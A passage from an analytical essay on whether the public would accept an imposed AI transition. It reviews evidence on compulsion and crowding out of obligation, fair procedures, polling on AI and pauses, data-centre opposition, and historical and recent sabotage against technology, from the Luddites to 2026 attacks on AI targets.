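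Schmelz and Bowles suggest several reasons why compulsion might backfire. People dislike losing their freedom, and an order may lead them to stop seeing the matter as a moral choice. In their data, more altruistic people were more willing to be vaccinated voluntarily, but not more willing under a mandate. People can also take compulsion as a sign that the government doesn't trust them, or knows they won't like what it is ordering. Finally, compulsion makes other people's example less persuasive, because a neighbour who had no choice about a vaccine hasn't shown any confidence in it. The same could happen with AI, since rivals can infer that a company's researchers take the danger seriously if it stops training voluntarily, but not if inspectors shut it down.

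The reaction was even stronger for climate policy. Schmelz and Bowles (2026), in *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design*, asked 3,306 Germans about measures such as keeping cars out of city centres and eating less meat. About 63 per cent agreed to heat their living rooms to no more than 21°C if this was voluntary, but only 25 per cent if the government enforced it. On average, the drop in agreement under enforcement was 52 per cent larger for the climate measures than for the pandemic ones.

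The best predictor of this aversion was the feeling that an enforced rule restricted one's freedom. The aversion was usually weaker among people who thought the measure would work. People convinced that masks and travel limits were effective agreed more readily when the rule was compulsory. Good alternatives may also help. Schmelz and Bowles suggest that Germans minded a limit on short flights less because they could take a train. Telling some respondents that the rules would stop others from free-riding, or that cutting emissions was a shared moral duty, hardly changed their answers.

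Nothing did much to reduce resistance to limits on meat and home heating, which people may see as intrusions on their bodies and homes. A ban on very large training runs would barely affect most people's private lives, so the public might object less, unless it took away AI tools they already used. It would affect engineers more directly. The finding about effectiveness probably matters for both groups, because a pause would seem pointless if everyone expected foreign laboratories to ignore it.

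Raising a penalty can reduce compliance if it crowds out enough of people's sense of obligation. In the compliance inequality from the discussion of Levi's work, an obligation of 40 and an expected penalty of 30 led 70 per cent of people to comply. Suppose the authority raises the expected penalty to 45, and people resent this so much that their obligation falls to 20. The total is now 65, so compliance drops to 65 per cent.

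In this example, each extra point of penalty removes one and a third points of obligation. If that continued, no obligation would remain when the penalty reached 60, and compliance would fall to its lowest point, 60 per cent. Further increases would then raise compliance again, because there would be no obligation left to lose. A penalty of 70 would bring compliance back to 70 per cent, but the authority would have to maintain more than twice the original penalty. If it then reduced the penalty to 30, only 30 per cent would comply until the obligation recovered. Half-hearted coercion could therefore be the worst choice for a steward. The German surveys measured agreement rather than compliance, so they can't be used to judge how realistic that rate of loss is.

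Crowding out is often only partial. In one laboratory experiment, weak legal penalties led people to do less to enforce social norms on one another, but compliance still rose overall. An authority can also lose support by failing to enforce a rule. *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process* accepts that mandates may undermine trust, but argues that governments might need them to keep the trust of the already vaccinated majority. Companies that obeyed an AI pause could likewise lose faith in a government that let others ignore it.

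Schmelz and Bowles don't reject mandates either. They describe a model in which a temporary ban on petrol and diesel cars in cities does lasting good despite the resentment it causes. Electric cars become cheaper to own as more people buy them, because manufacturers can make more of them and charging stations become profitable. If the ban pushes sales past a tipping point, people will keep buying electric cars after the government lifts it. If the ban damages people's environmental values too badly, there is no tipping point and the ban has to be permanent.

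An AI pause may not sustain itself in this way. As more developers stop, anyone who continues can gain a larger lead, and better chips and methods could make cheating cheaper every year. A temporary pause would be more likely to sustain itself if it bought time for something that changed developers' incentives, such as reliable monitoring or agreement about the danger.

### Paying people to accept

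Offering objectors compensation instead of threatening them can backfire on a steward. In the best-known study showing this, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents in 1993 whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository in their community, and 50.8 per cent said yes. When the same people were asked whether they would accept it if the Swiss parliament compensated everyone living there, support fell to 24.6 per cent. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that the money had displaced a sense of civic duty.

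These were survey answers, and money does not always have this effect. Schmelz and Bowles point to Ireland's small 2002 tax on plastic bags, which almost eliminated their use, apparently by reminding people of their environmental values. The tax charged people for doing something harmful, whereas the Swiss were considering payment for putting up with something harmful. An AI company that promised the public a share of its profits in return for accepting a risk of disaster would be closer to the Swiss case, and some people might see the offer as a bribe. Governments might be just as suspicious of an offer to share AI's benefits.

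### Fair procedures and favourable outcomes

Most people affected by a decision about superintelligence will have no vote on it, so a steward would have to win their acceptance another way. A fair procedure is the obvious candidate, but people also care about getting what they want, and their opinion of the result affects their opinion of the procedure.

Swedish political scientists tried to measure both influences in 27 experiments. In nine of them, they gave each school class about $290 on average, which went either to Doctors Without Borders or to a class party. They varied how the classes reached the decision, for instance by a direct vote or by leaving it to experts. The other 18 experiments used imaginary decisions, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools. Afterwards, participants rated how fair the process had been and how willing they were to accept the decision and comply with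 it.

Getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance about twice as much as a better procedure did. In many of the experiments, the better procedure was a direct vote, probably the most persuasive procedure a democracy has. Whether experts or elected representatives made the decision rarely affected acceptance. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* likewise reports that people in two survey experiments found a decision much more acceptable when it matched their preference.

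Earlier research can make fair procedures seem more effective at winning acceptance than they are, because people who think a process was fair tend to accept its result. A procedure must first make people see the process as fairer, and that perception must then make them more accepting. Suppose a vote raises perceived fairness by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each full point of perceived fairness raises acceptance by 0.5. The vote then raises acceptance by only 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Some of the apparent link between perceived fairness and acceptance also runs the other way, since people who like a decision are more inclined to call the process fair.

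Procedures seem to matter even less when people care a great deal about the issue. In survey experiments in Switzerland and the United States, procedures made no difference to people who considered the issue important, and other research has found the same for people with strong moral convictions about the outcome. Many of those who object most to superintelligence, or to a ban on it, have such convictions, so a hearing is unlikely to satisfy them.

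Even so, half the effect of winning is substantial, because a steward can offer a fair procedure to everyone at once. A choice between building superintelligence and forbidding it will disappoint many people, and a fair procedure is one of the few things that might reconcile them to it. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) found that decision-makers who had met behind closed doors could make their decisions significantly more legitimate by carefully explaining their reasons afterwards. Opening up the whole process did better only if it showed people arguing respectfully and rationally. A steward with security secrets to protect could therefore gain some legitimacy by publishing its reasons and keeping the rest private.

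Outcome favourability is also broader than self-interest. In the Swedish experiments, it meant only that the decision matched what a person wanted, for whatever reason. A steward could increase favourability by persuading people that the decision was right or by changing it. For example, a pause that exempted medical research would give some opponents part of what they wanted.

### Experiments on rules for AI

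Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, address the subject more directly. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. Respondents chose their preferred proposal in each pair and rated both.

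On average, people preferred safety, government control and international rules. Putting safety first raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, roughly four times the effect of either of the other features. A rule's purpose therefore mattered more than who would run it, much as outcomes mattered more than procedures in Sweden. People rated even the less popular options above the midpoint of the scale.

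China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, were exceptions to the preference for international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, so a global body that looked legitimate in Brazil or Germany might look less so in the two countries whose cooperation it needed most. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that people are more likely to comply with regulation that matches their preferences, but their experiment did not test this, because respondents only compared proposals and never had to live under one they had rejected. To measure the effect of imposition, researchers would have to give people the same AI rule, tell some that their representatives had agreed to it and others that a foreign government or a company had forced it through, and compare how many in each group complied.

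Older research on attitudes to AI does little to fill the gap. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies published between 2011 and early 2025. Nearly 60 per cent relied on surveys, and only 12.4 per cent used survey experiments. Hardly any dealt with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Most covered AI in general or particular uses, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, which a person can often decline and a government can withdraw.

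### From small stakes to irreversible ones

Players at Brown earned about $25 for half an hour and were guaranteed a profit. Dal Bó and colleagues think their findings may apply to villages, workplaces and academic departments, but say it is unclear whether they apply to whole nations. The experiment is even less like a decision that affects eight billion people. In a group of four, one vote can easily decide the result, and people may feel that they helped make the rule. Few citizens could feel that way about a treaty between governments. Tyran and Feld are more optimistic about large groups, arguing that a referendum lets voters show one another that they intend to obey, which millions of people could never do face to face.

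Higher stakes probably make the outcome matter more relative to the procedure, judging from the experiments in which procedures stopped mattering once people cared enough. People may also be more forgiving of compulsion when the stakes are higher, provided they believe the measure will work. The German surveys support this. Respondents who thought masks were effective welcomed a mandate, but a fifteenfold rise in infections did not by itself make compulsory vaccination more popular.

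Most of this evidence also comes from liberal democracies, where political defeats are rarely final. A German who hated the pandemic rules could challenge them in court, vote against the government or wait for the rules to lapse. People have good reason to accept a decision they dislike if they may win a later one, but superintelligence might remove that chance. In this respect, the experiments probably understate how strongly people would object to an imposed AI transition. If the East German results are a guide, the experiments may overstate objections in countries with authoritarian governments, because people there may be more used to compulsion.

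We can learn even less from the studies about violent or organised resistance. In all of them, resisting meant withholding some points, refusing to cooperate or choosing a lower number on a scale. A student risks almost nothing by doing this, unlike someone who could go to prison for cutting the power to a data centre.

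## How does the public now regard the way AI is being developed?

Most Americans distrust the people who build AI, and in several long-running polls they have become more negative about the technology while using it more. But someone can distrust the builders and still think they have the right to decide how AI is developed. Pollsters mostly ask about fear, trust and preferred policies, and seldom ask who has the right to decide, which is the belief that matters most to the claim about illegitimate transitions.

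### Fear of the technology

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five recent American surveys that all used random samples. He left out panels that anyone can sign up to, because these can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3 per cent did when the Pew Research Center asked a random sample.

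In all five surveys, more people were negative about AI than positive. Pew asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. About 52 per cent were more concerned, 9 per cent were more excited, and 37 per cent chose the middle answer. People who were more concerned outnumbered those who were more excited by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026.

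The gap between negative and positive views of AI depends on the answers people can choose from. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll of 2,545 adults in which 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 42 per cent called it good. The gap looks much narrower than in Pew's survey, probably because hardly anyone could give a neutral answer.

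Public opinion of AI improved between 2023 and 2025, then worsened again. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39 per cent of adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 per cent a year earlier but close to the 40 per cent recorded in 2023.

Fear of extinction is widespread but often mild. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September, 38 per cent of adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35 per cent were somewhat concerned. Roser treats all 73 per cent as believing that the risk exists, but in the October poll only 33 per cent rated the risk of extinction as high. Perhaps a third of Americans are seriously alarmed, and a similar number are uneasy.

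Quinnipiac also found that 52 per cent of respondents worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent worried more about AI agents doing harm on their own. People who mainly fear misuse have more reason to care who controls the technology, so better safety engineering alone may not win them over.

### Distrust of the people in charge

In a Quinnipiac poll, 45 per cent of adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and 29 per cent answered "not so much". Pew asked about technology leaders in general and got slightly more favourable answers. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that 33 per cent had confidence in them in November, a lower share than for any other group Pew asked about.

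People can distrust AI companies and still see some good motives in them. When CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults in May, 78 per cent thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, and 71 per cent thought they were trying to advance science and medicine. At least 49 per cent must have believed both.

The public trusts governments only slightly more than technology companies. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports an October survey of 2,980 adults. About 71 per cent did not trust big technology companies at all to do what was best for society when developing data centres, and 59 per cent said the same of the national government. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63 per cent of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate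 AI properly. Neither party has gained much from this distrust. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 adults, in which 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent neither.

Yet 76 per cent of Agsten and Bruine de Bruin's respondents said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Since 59 per cent had no trust in the government on data centres, at least about a third of the sample must hold both views. They may think regulating AI is the government's job even though they expect it to do the job badly. That would be a form of legitimacy without trust, which would be useful to a government steward. Or they may simply want somebody to restrain the companies, and only the government has the power to do it.

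The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, came closer to asking about the right to decide when it asked Americans who should determine the development of AI that surpasses humans. International bodies were among the top choices, but the answers only rank preferences, and a person can prefer an international body and still accept a decision by Congress. Levi and colleagues used African surveys with a better question, which was whether an authority always has the right to make people comply. Pollsters could ask the same about an AI regulator, a company or a treaty organisation, and then ask whether people would obey it if they disagreed.

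Some of this opinion also seems to depend on who is in office. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports survey results showing that, between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, the share of Democrats with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 per cent, while the share of Republicans rose from 45 to 56 per cent. The overall figure stayed at about 46 per cent. The change from a Democratic to a Republican president during that period is probably part of the explanation. In Easton's terms, this confidence looks more like specific support than diffuse support, and a steward that relied on it could lose much of it at the next election.

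### Slowing, pausing or banning

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In Labow's poll, 64 per cent said so and only 8 per cent said it was too slow. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* had put the figures at 63 and 2 per cent. Americans agree much less on what to do about it, and their answers depend heavily on the alternatives that pollsters offer.

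Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. About 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. The Future of Life Institute asked about a pause on its own, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety was proven.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had similar support. It would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. In a September poll by Data for Progress, 68 per cent of more than 1,300 likely voters backed the bill, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. But the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that most preferred measures for the safe deployment of AI to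 either a ban or no restrictions on developers.

| Poll | What people could choose | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | To support or oppose an immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds in support |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | To support or oppose a temporary pause and a ban on superintelligence | 68 per cent in support |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Four paces of development | 30 per cent for stopping, 47 per cent for slowing down |
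| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Safety measures, a ban or very few rules | A majority for safety measures |

Support for stopping falls by about half when slowing down is also an option. Many people who say yes to a pause probably want someone to take the danger seriously and would accept a weaker measure. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also concluded in September that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. It also helps to know who paid for a poll, since advocacy groups or firms close to a political cause ran three of the four in the table.

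*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligence. People can oppose this without wanting to give up the AI they already have.

Given this imbalance, a steward that forced a slowdown on the industry would start with a much friendlier American public than a company that raced ahead alone. However, respondents give up nothing by agreeing that AI should slow down. Quinnipiac came closest to testing a trade-off when it asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86 per cent said yes. It is much less clear how people would react if a pause took away a tool they used at work, or required threats against another country.

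### Which rules, and whose

Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment in seven countries avoids some of the problems with wording, because respondents had to weigh one feature of a regulation against another. Each person chose between two proposals nine times, three times each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Lundgren and Tallberg introduced each topic with a balanced account of the benefits and risks.

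People favored safety over innovation about equally strongly in policing, warfare and the workplace, but their views on who should write the rules varied. They preferred governments to technology firms for policing and warfare, but had no clear preference between the two for the workplace. Support for international rules was strongest for warfare, where one country's choices most obviously endanger another.

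Preferences also differed widely between countries. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government rules. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people are more open to private authority where the state seems less able to manage a complex technology. A company acting as steward might therefore meet less hostility in Brazil than in Germany, though letting firms write workplace rules is very different from letting a foreign firm build superintelligence.

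American policy and public opinion have moved in opposite directions. ABC News reports that President Trump met technology leaders at the White House in September 2026 and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. If people respond to a mismatch between rules and values as Beetham expects, such an arrangement could lose support quickly after an accident.

Before presenting the choices, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. Those who saw AI as a risk agreed more, but agreement was not significantly linked to trust in technology firms or government. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, however, call distrust of big technology companies a key predictor of wanting more regulation. Both findings may hold, because Lundgren and Tallberg compared people with similar views of the risk. If fear makes people both distrust companies and want regulation,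 distrust will predict support for regulation until researchers account for fear. In that case, a company could gain trust without reducing demand for regulation.

Lundgren and Tallberg recruited respondents from commercial online panels and set quotas for age, gender and education, so Roser's warning about such panels applies to their estimates of how many people hold a view. Their comparisons between proposals are more reliable, because they assigned the proposals' features at random. The results also held when they kept only the people who passed a hard attention check.

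### China and other places with little data

In the same survey, agreement that AI needs regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States. Chinese respondents leaned towards safety over innovation, but not by a statistically significant margin. They may value growth more highly, as Lundgren and Tallberg suggest. Some may also have been reluctant to tell a stranger that they disagreed with their government's priorities, which is a problem for any opinion survey in an authoritarian country.

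In 2026, some people in China lost an AI service they cared about. In April, five state agencies issued rules, in force from July, for chatbots that simulate human companionship. Several large providers restricted or closed their users' companions, while others continued with changes. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang et al., 2026) examines 89 posts about this on the social network RedNote, along with some 3,400 comments and replies.

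Users disputed whether the restrictions were proportionate and who was to blame. Some argued that if one company could comply and stay open, another must have chosen to close. Others replied that the services differed too much to compare. People helped one another save conversations, and moved to other platforms or tried to rebuild their companions on their own computers. They also disagreed over which targets and tactics were acceptable.

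Yuan and colleagues aimed to understand users' arguments rather than measure how common each opinion was. RedNote's users are mostly young and urban, and posts that censors had removed would be missing. Still, the episode is a small example of imposed restraint. It suggests that people judge a restriction partly by how each company carries it out, and that determined users will look for ways around it. Rebuilding a companion at home is fairly harmless, but anyone enforcing an AI pause would have to worry about people doing the same with more dangerous systems.

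Evidence from most other countries is much thinner. Of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 28.3 per cent covered the United States. No other country reached 10 per cent, including China at 8.4 per cent. Most of the 2026 polls described above on pausing AI or banning superintelligence are American too, so they can't show whether people elsewhere would accept an American decision to build superintelligence or to forbid it.

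### Using AI while disapproving of it

More than a billion people now use AI even though disapproval is widespread, and the same person can both use it and disapprove of it. The Rutgers survey covered 5,154 American adults in July 2026, using a non-random online sample. The share who had used a major AI tool had risen from 50 to 72 per cent in under two years, and the share who were angry about AI had risen from 19 to 30 per cent. Among daily users, 48 per cent were worried about AI, compared with 50 per cent of all adults.

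Young Americans show the same combination. In earlier CBS News polling, they reported using AI more than older people did. But in the ABC News poll, 65 per cent of those under 30 called it bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over. Gallup found that 20 per cent of adults under 30 trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 30 per cent a year earlier.

One reason is that the benefits of using AI go to the user, while most of the feared harms fall on everyone. In the ABC News poll, 50 per cent said AI was good for them personally but only 42 per cent said it was good for society. A student who stops using chatbots gets a worse essay and does not change the job market or the risk of extinction. Some people also have little choice. In the Rutgers survey, 31 per cent of employed adults said their job required them to use AI.

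People can also accept AI as a tool but not as a decision-maker. Fewer than one in ten of the Rutgers respondents would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on matters such as hiring, loans or parole.

Many researchers define acceptance of AI as willingness to use it, as Biały and colleagues note. By that definition, a worried daily user who wants strict regulation accepts AI. In Agsten and Bruine de Bruin's survey, 73 per cent of daily users wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. Using AI doesn't show that she accepts the authority of whoever is building it, because in Weber's terms she is acting from material interest. Her disapproval doesn't show that she rejects that authority either, because she might obey a law that she had voted against.

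Heavy use of AI probably affects what people would tolerate. It gives a company steward some protection, since customers who depend on a product are slow to boycott it. The same dependence could lead people to resist an enforced pause if it reached systems they already use, as the Chinese companion rules did.

### Opposition within the law

Opposition has been most visible in disputes over data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. About two-thirds of Americans in the ABC News poll opposed building new ones anywhere in the country, and a larger share opposed having them in their own community. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center polled 1,330 people in February and March, 49 per cent opposed construction in their area, 21 per cent supported it and 30 per cent were neutral.

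Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks disputes over data centres, counted 142 opposition groups in 24 states. It estimated that local opposition helped to block $18 billion worth of projects and delay another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025, and that projects worth $98 billion were blocked or delayed in the next three months. A few very large projects can dominate such totals, and a developer who loses in one county may build in another. Local governments have also suspended construction. St Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025, and by early 2026 lawmakers in several states, including New York, had proposed statewide moratoria.

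People oppose data centres because of electricity bills, water, noise and land, so these campaigns are only loosely connected to views about superintelligence. Someone who would object equally to a warehouse is not judging who should steer AI. But the campaigns can slow an AI project whatever motivates people to join them, and they give people who do reject the project a way to act against it.

AI also became an issue in the November 2026 midterm elections, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, in the publication Transformer, concludes that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It adds that campaign groups funded by the AI industry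 did poorly, while groups favouring safety did well.

Apart from isolated acts of violence, American opponents have mostly worked through planning meetings, courts and elections. A resident who asks the county to refuse a permit rejects the project but accepts the county's right to decide, much as the Chinese tax protesters appealed to the state's own rules. Lawful opposition on this scale is a mixed sign for a steward, because it shows that many people want to stop what the companies are doing but still expect the political system to respond.

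That expectation could weaken if the government closed off these channels. For example, Congress has considered barring states from regulating AI. In Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), nearly three in five likely voters opposed such a bar, and 53 per cent trusted state and local leaders more than politicians in Washington to regulate AI appropriately. Public Citizen is an advocacy group that also opposes the bar. A federal steward that overrode the states to speed up construction would take the decision away from the officials most of these voters trusted more.

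## When does opposition to a technology turn into sabotage?

Most opponents of AI have stayed within the law, but a few have attacked buildings, power lines and people. Some AI strategists claim that an illegitimate transition is dangerous. If they are right, the attackers should be people who think that nobody had the right to impose the technology on them. But the attackers might also have lost money because of the technology, or believed something false about it. The best evidence comes from two English uprisings against machines, in 1811–12 and 1830, because good records survive of what people attacked and where.

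### The Luddites

The Luddites were textile workers who destroyed machinery and sent threatening letters in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. The first of them, the stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire, had a narrower complaint than the blind hatred of technology their name now stands for. Randall (2006) explains in *'Engines of Mischief'* that merchants called hosiers paid these knitters by the piece, and in 1811 some were cutting the rates. Some also used wide frames to make flat cloth, which they cut up and sewed into cheap stockings. Knitters had long used the same frames for other garments without dispute. They objected to the cheap stockings, which they believed broke a royal charter granted by Charles II. The charter allowed the destruction of frames that made "spurious articles".

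The knitters chose their targets accordingly. In November 1811, a crowd forced its way into a hosier's house after gunfire from inside killed one of the attackers. They smashed all his wide frames and, in revenge, his furniture, but left his standard frames alone. A Luddite song described the frames as condemned to death by a unanimous vote of the trade. History Today's *Yorkshire's Luddites* takes the movement's mock-legal language as a sign that its members thought their actions were right, or even lawful.

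But the timing of the attacks followed wages and trade. After knitters broke 50 frames in one village in March 1811, the hosiers recommended a return to the old prices for properly made stockings, and the peace seems to have lasted through the summer. Attacks resumed in the autumn as trade worsened and more hosiers turned to wide frames. They eased after new price agreements, then increased again when it became clear that many hosiers would ignore those agreements. The knitters had the same charter throughout, so their sense of being in the right can't explain these changes. It probably had more effect on what they attacked and how their neighbours reacted.

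Local sympathy made the Luddites hard to prosecute. Nottingham's authorities had about £2,000 to offer in rewards but admitted failure, and the town clerk complained that almost everyone in the trade supported the Luddites. In February 1812, he warned that his informants would stop helping if frame-breaking became a capital offence, because they refused to send anyone to the gallows. Parliament made it one anyway, and the new law was useless for prosecutions, as he had predicted. But together with extra troops, it frightened the region into an uneasy quiet.

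The Luddites only partly fit the idea that people may turn to violence when they have no lawful way to get what they want. The Nottinghamshire knitters organised a petition to Parliament after most of the frame-breaking, and the House of Lords rejected their bill in July 1812. By then they had seen employers break several agreements. In Yorkshire, the legal defeat came first, when Parliament repealed the old laws regulating the woollen industry in 1809. The cloth finishers there began smashing the machines that threatened their trade in February 1812, nearly three years later and in the middle of a depression.

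### The Swing riots

The Swing riots, named after the imaginary Captain Swing, began in Kent in August 1830. Farm labourers and village craftsmen committed more than 3,000 acts of arson, looting, machine-breaking and violence against the authorities in 45 counties. One of their main targets was the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husk. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-drawn machine let one worker do the work of five.

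To find out how much the machines contributed to the riots, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched 118,758 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned one, typically notices of farms for sale or to let. They also counted machines listed in official surveys of agriculture, then compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6 per cent of parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 per cent of those with at least one.

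This comparison could understate the machines' effect on riots, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. It could also overstate the effect, because some parishes may have had both machines and riots for an unrelated reason. Caprettini and Voth addressed both problems by looking at the soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Since the clay was there long before the machines, a lack of riots in clay parishes would suggest that the machines had caused the riots elsewhere.

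After adjusting for population density and other differences, they found that a parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than one with no heavy soil, and 0.218 fewer riots. If soil affected riots only through the machines, then

extra riots per recorded machine = 0.218 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 6.4

Clay parishes had been no calmer than others before 1830, and they had similar occupations and spent similar amounts on poor relief, which makes it less likely that soil affected the riots in some other way. The estimate of 6.4 extra riots per machine still looks high, because a simple comparison gives only about 0.4. Missing records probably explain much of the difference. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes appear in the advertisements. If the advertisements covered about one machine in nine, the 6.4 riots should be divided among nine machines,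 which gives about 0.7 riots for each.

Economic loss seems to explain much of the rioting in 1830. Hardly any farm labourers could vote, and farmers installed machines without asking their permission, so a general feeling of imposition can't explain why riots clustered in wheat country. The link between machines and riots was also about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns, where other jobs were harder to find. It was also stronger where landowners had fenced off more of the common land, though labourers could have resented this as an injustice as well as a loss of income. Caprettini and Voth call both results suggestive.

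Machines were not the only cause of the riots. Voth told the American Economic Association that the riots were like a wildfire, in which someone will always throw a match and the real question is why the forest is dry. A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium had helped create the conditions for unrest. The army eventually put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. An earlier version of the study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reports that riot areas adopted new technology more slowly for decades, but the published article does not include this finding.

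The Swing riots suggest that sabotage could follow if AI destroyed many jobs quickly in a few places, even if most of the country accepted the steward's right to decide. Caprettini and Voth note that unrest over technological unemployment has been rare. They add that, unlike threshing machines, most later inventions displaced workers more gradually and often created skilled jobs.

### Phone masts in 2020

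In the spring of 2020, people destroyed about 90 mobile phone masts in Britain after online rumours linked 5G mobile networks to COVID-19. There were similar attacks in the Netherlands, Canada and the United States. Unlike the Swing rioters, the attackers had not lost jobs to the technology they destroyed.

The main cause here was a false belief about harm. Many of the rumours also blamed powerful elites, so believers presumably thought someone had wronged them, but that judgement depended on the supposed harm. Someone who is convinced that a mast is making her children ill won't be satisfied to learn that it has planning permission, and she won't trust a public consultation if she thinks the officials are part of the plot. Fair procedures can do little to reassure a steward in this position, although good information from people she trusts might help.

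AI could provoke similar false rumours, but it also has real victims. Several families, for example, have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of teenagers. A campaign against AI would therefore have better evidence than the campaign against 5G had.

### Attacks since November 2025

*War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) describes a series of recent attacks in Europe and North America. The table lists those most closely connected with AI or data centres and adds a later attack in Montreal.

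| Date | Target | Damage | Responsibility and legal position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | Construction site of an AI campus at an Equinix data centre in Meudon, France | Fire at the site | An anarchist cell claimed it |
| January 2026 | Power cables in Berlin | 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses lost power | The anarchist network Vulkangruppe claimed it |
| 6 April 2026 | Home of a city councillor in Indianapolis | 13 shots fired into the house | Lubrano names no suspect |
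| 10 April 2026 | Home of Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, in San Francisco | Altman unharmed | A man faces federal and local charges and denies attempted murder |
| 15 September 2026 | Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and another AI company's building | Broken windows and graffiti | Police arrested a woman and released her without conditions |

AI was one of several grievances in the European attacks. The Meudon cell accused Equinix of complicity in mass surveillance and the war in Gaza. The Vulkangruppe said it wanted to disrupt the fossil fuel industry as well as power-hungry data centres. Lubrano mentions no arrests in either case. On 7 April, anarchists also claimed attacks on the building site of a university technology centre in Pisa and on electrical facilities that supply arms factories near Bourges, France. Four days earlier, Italian police had arrested a 26-year-old in Rome on suspicion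 of preparing terrorist acts. He allegedly ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers that called for the destruction of technological society.

The Indianapolis shooting seems to have had a local cause. Less than a week earlier, the councillor, Ron Gibson, had supported a data centre in his district despite protests from residents worried about its effects on the environment and the neighbourhood. He found a note reading "No Data Centers" under his doormat.

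Prosecutors accuse a 20-year-old from Texas of throwing a firebomb at Altman's house and then threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside. Prosecutors also say he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). His lawyer said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and the court set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. In June, detectives were trying to identify a woman who might have helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

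The accused man had allegedly written that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. He had also reportedly talked of "Luigi'ing" technology executives. This referred to Luigi Mangione, who shot dead the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024 and has since admitted it, according to CBS News' *Luigi Mangione pleads guilty in federal case*. If the allegations are true, the attack's possible causes include fear of extinction, Mangione's example and mental illness. Nobody could say with confidence that the attack would have been prevented if OpenAI had seemed more entitled to build its technology.

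The Montreal attack did less damage than some headlines implied. The police described only smashed windows and spray paint, both in The Canadian Press' *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026) and in the statement that Wilkins quotes in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (2026). Wilkins also reports graffiti that read "burn the data centers". The police believe about ten people took part.

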